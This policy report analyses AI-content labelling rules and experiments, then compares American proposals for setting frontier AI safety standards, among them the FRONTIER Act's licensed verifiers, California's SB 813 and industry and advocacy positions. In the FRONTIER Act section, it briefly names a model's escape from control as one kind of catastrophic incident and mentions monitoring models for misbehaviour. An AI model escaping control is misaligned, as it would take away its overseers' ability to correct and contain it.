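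China's state standard is also more specific in places. The text of a visible label on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side. An inspector can measure that directly, but needs an agreed test to check whether a mark is "robust". The state could issue the standard without companies' agreement, but it could not make metadata harder to remove. The Chinese rules only encourage hidden watermarks, so they rely heavily on metadata, the weaker of the two marks that the European code combines.

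### Labels and deception

Audits can show whether a tool adds a mark and whether a platform displays a label. They can also check whether labels are correct, as researchers did for American television ratings. Finding out whether labels reduce deception requires an experiment comparing what people believe with and without them.

Such experiments have produced mixed results. In their 2026 review of earlier work, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content or resist misinformation. In other studies, deepfakes still influenced people despite a warning, labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI pictures, or people became more likely to believe misleading content that had no label.

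The last effect could cancel the benefit of partial labelling. Suppose viewers would believe 50 out of 100 deepfakes if none were labelled. A platform then labels 33, and viewers believe only 20% of those. But they now take a missing label as a sign that a video is real, so they believe 65% of the other 67. They would still believe about 50 deepfakes, even though an audit would correctly record that a third were labelled.

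## American proposals on who should set AI safety standards

Researchers could test Europe's marking measures on real products, but most American measures on AI safety standards are too new for that. The evidence consists of statutes and bills, which show what their drafters wanted and what incentives they created, but not how companies or regulators will behave.

These texts leave the content of safety standards to each developer, to private verifiers or to a government agency. None of them orders opposing industries to agree on a standard by a set date, as the Hollings bill would have done.

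### State laws that name no standard

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework for their most advanced models. According to the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't list any standards or specify who decides whether the industry has reached a consensus.

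One developer could promise to have outside biologists check whether its model helps novices make a weapon, while another promises only to give the model exam questions. Both would comply with the state laws if they kept their promises. The advantage over section 512(i) of copyright law is that no company can escape its duty by refusing to agree on a standard, but nobody has set a minimum. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes this criticism in its federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which calls the state laws necessary first steps that do not guarantee an adequate framework.

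New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general model and take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who can only compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework can find broken promises but has no basis for rejecting a weak framework.

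### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal tries to fill that gap with private verifiers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
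- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer followed it.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally.

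The Commerce Department would license the verifiers through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, metrics, procedure for correcting problems and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. The law would therefore not cover a dangerous model trained with 10²⁵ operations until Congress amended it.

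### Who would decide what is adequate

Under the bill, Congress would set only a general test: safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

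Suppose a model should bring $40 billion in benefits but could help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. If verifiers value each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the probability of the attack at 1% would count an expected loss of $10 billion and approve the safeguards, while one who puts it at 10% would count $100 billion and reject them. The bill sets no method for estimating the probability, valuing a death or deciding whose benefits to count.

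The test also compares total benefits with total risk, which could excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. In the first verifier's calculation, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would avoid an expected loss of $5 billion, but the developer could pass without it because the benefits already exceed the risk. A better test would also weigh the benefit of each further safeguard against its cost.

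In practice, verifiers would propose what "adequate" means, and the Under Secretary would accept or reject their proposals. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and verifiers' assessments, and could use them to settle part of the definition. If those requirements were loose, the Under Secretary could license two verifiers with quite different methods, and the meaning of "adequate" would depend on which one a company hired. Requiring government approval should help the scheme survive a challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine.

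A negative verdict would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond. The verifier would then give an opinion on that response, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the original assessment. Failing to hire a verifier or to give it access could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no specific penalty for failing to take corrective action a verifier recommends, though the Under Secretary must write rules on when such action is mandatory.

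Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophe would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The response to anything less, such as a developer narrowly failing a bioweapon test, would depend on the Under Secretary's rules and on public pressure.

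### A duty that might never begin

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first licence went to a verifier with capacity for a client, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the rules took six months and the first such licence another nine, the duty would begin 27 months after the law passed.

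A shortage of verifiers is a real possibility, since ARI writes that no healthy market for them exists today. The bill's published frameworks, annual compliance audits and emergency powers are a partial fallback because they do not depend on licensed verifiers. But none of them provides a regular outside judgement of whether a framework is good enough. A fixed date on which government examiners had to take over would fill that gap and remove any benefit developers might gain from a shortage.

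### Verifiers who compete for customers

Developers would choose their own verifiers and presumably pay them, which could reward leniency. Suppose a strict verifier's tests delay each release by three months and a lenient verifier's by one. If each month of delay costs the developer $100 million, choosing the lenient verifier saves $200 million per release, probably far more than any difference in fees. A strict verifier could therefore lose clients even if no one had shown its methods to be wrong.

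The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against this:

- The Under Secretary must set rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding.
- Verifiers send their reports to the government at the same time as to the developer, so the developer can't ask for a softer version first.
- The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check a verifier's findings.
- A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.
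- Congress's audit office reports each year on how independent the verifiers are.

The threat of losing a licence is the strongest of these in theory, but to use it before a disaster, the Under Secretary would need experts able to repeat the verifier's work. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse to examine a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But with this much immunity, a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its licence.

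An experiment on pollution audits suggests a better safeguard. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the overall result doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than an estimate of how much an AI model would help a terrorist.

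ARI's blueprint includes a version of this safeguard. At first, government examiners would do all the checking. Later, each developer would choose one accredited verifier for each type of risk, and government examiners would check the same risk. In the final phase, the government would assign a second verifier in place of its own examiners. Having two reports on the same model would make a lenient verifier easier to spot, but it would also mean more work for everyone.

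### California's SB 813 and the missing reward

California has already passed a law on voluntary private verification. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, SB 813, in February 2025, and it changed a great deal before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) describes an early version that told the attorney general to designate private organisations to write safety standards and certify models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version that replaced this arrangement with a seven-member state commission, which would have published both minimum standards and more demanding ones.

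The final law drops the commission and the duty to write standards. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Of all the American texts, this comes closest to requiring a multi-stakeholder negotiation, but the groups' members don't have to agree on anything. The agency reports the groups' findings to the legislature. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

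The bill also lost most of the legal protection it had offered developers. A cost estimate in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) mentions a rebuttable presumption. In an earlier version of the bill, this meant that courts would assume the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

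Suppose a developer faces a possible $500 million judgment and has a 30% chance of losing. If an audit gave the developer a legal presumption that cut that chance to 10%, the audit would be worth $100 million on average. If the audit were just one more piece of evidence and cut the chance to 28%, it would be worth $10 million. A developer deciding only on this basis would pay $15 million for an audit in the first case but not in the second, though it might still want one to reassure customers or insurers.

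Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would give companies a strong reason to join, but people harmed by that misuse could lose their best chance of compensation.

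### Government, industry or verifiers

ARI would have a federal regulator write the minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed schedule, with developers and independent researchers contributing evidence. New standards could never lower the public's margin of safety. Private verifiers could eventually check whether a developer followed its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework was adequate. The plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

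ARI (2026) also signed a letter to the Senate on 16 September with 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. They welcomed the leading developers' recent voluntary transparency commitments but objected that these go only as far as the companies allow.

This position keeps the decision with accountable officials, but they would need to know enough to set good standards and to use their power fairly. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of advanced models without specifying its criteria. Published standards would make such decisions easier to challenge, though officials could still write poor standards. ARI also accepts that government examiners will probably be unable to keep up with the work as the industry grows.

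OpenAI wants the leading developers to start writing standards together now. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), proposed starting with how companies monitor their models for misbehaviour. He said industry standards should "complement—not replace" mandatory federal rules and endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company also supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, though not the whole bill.

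OpenAI and the signatories of the letter agree that Congress should impose binding rules, but they differ over how much of the content companies should write first. Developers could start without waiting for Congress, but without other participants they could easily adopt their existing practices as the standard. Lehane also wants shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and such an agreement among competitors could raise antitrust questions.

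Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, wants expert verifiers to develop standards to meet a public goal. It argues, in a passage quoted in the Senate analysis, that such bodies can adapt faster than fixed rules. Its examples are the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the federal standards agency's work on cybersecurity and the LEED label for green buildings. In each example, one body writes a standard for many organisations to use, so the examples don't show that competing verifiers can each write their own standard without lowering their demands. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the January version of SB 813 lacked clear incentives and could depart from national and international standards.

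Anthropic's position combines independent evaluation with government power to stop a release. A framework it published in June 2026, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the conclusions. In an essay published at the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to airplanes and said the government should block models that fail high safety standards. The public could learn from a critical review even if it had no legal effect, but someone would still have to define the standards for blocking a model.

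The table compares the proposals by the five parts of a negotiated mandate.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they decide | Deadline | What developers gain | If no standard emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's framework law | Each developer | Its own safety framework | Already in force | No special protection | The duty to publish a framework still applies |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Verifiers propose; the Commerce Department approves | How to judge safeguards | 180 days for rules; none for the first licence | Relief from overlapping state rules | No verification duty; other duties and emergency powers remain |
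| SB 813 | A state agency, after consulting working groups | Criteria for designating verifiers | 1 January 2028 | An audit may help in court | Ordinary law applies |
| Ball's proposal | Private bodies that the government authorises | Standards for certification | None | Protection from some lawsuits | Ordinary liability applies |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Minimum standards for frameworks | A fixed review schedule | No duplication of equal or weaker state rules | The regulator decides without agreement |
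| OpenAI's industry standards | Leading developers | Shared practices, starting with monitoring | None | Influence over later rules | Depends on Congress and the states |

None of these arrangements requires developers and their critics to agree. As with the Australian codes, neither side can block a decision by holding out, but the public depends on whoever makes it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lenient Under Secretary could license lenient verifiers, and the bill gives consumer groups and independent researchers no vote to prevent this.

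### What the federal standards agency can do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, already writes guidance on AI. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage risks. It does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could follow it and still choose a dangerous threshold for releasing a model.

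A legislature can give such guidance legal weight by referring to it in a statute. Texas, for example, offers a defence to firms that follow a recognised framework. California's reference to "national standards" has a weaker effect. If NIST published a method for testing models for bioweapon risks, a developer would probably have to explain how it approached that method, but could still choose a different one.

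NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models and works with developers under voluntary agreements. A June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have expanded this role. CAISI would have kept writing voluntary guidelines, licensed the private verifiers and received up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The July bill instead has the new Under Secretary license the verifiers.

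Separating technical work from regulation has a drawback. CAISI's technical staff are well placed to recognise a poor test, and the Under Secretary would need similar expertise to judge a verifier's plan. But developers may share information more freely with an agency that cannot penalise them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for the safety of advanced models. ARI would use CAISI's technical analysis to inform standards that a regulator then makes binding.

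### The revision after the November elections

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. This is the bill's main benefit to developers, since the bill gives them no protection from lawsuits.

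The limit on state laws would take effect as soon as the bill becomes law, but the federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later. If courts read the limit to cover existing state laws, as the sponsors seem to intend, developers could go for up to a year without a state or federal duty to publish a framework. The June draft would have lifted its broader limit on state laws after three years, but the limit in the July version has no end date.

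Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

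On 19 November Trahan released a summary of the revised bill. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still not public, so it is too early to say whether the revision changes how verifiers get their licences or what happens when they reject a developer's safeguards.

The change to state laws would close the gap in timing, because stricter state duties would stay in force until the federal ones began. It would also make the bargain worse for developers, who would take on federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the computer industry association CCIA, called for a consistent national approach. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state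 representative from Utah, responded to the case for even a temporary limit on state laws by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.
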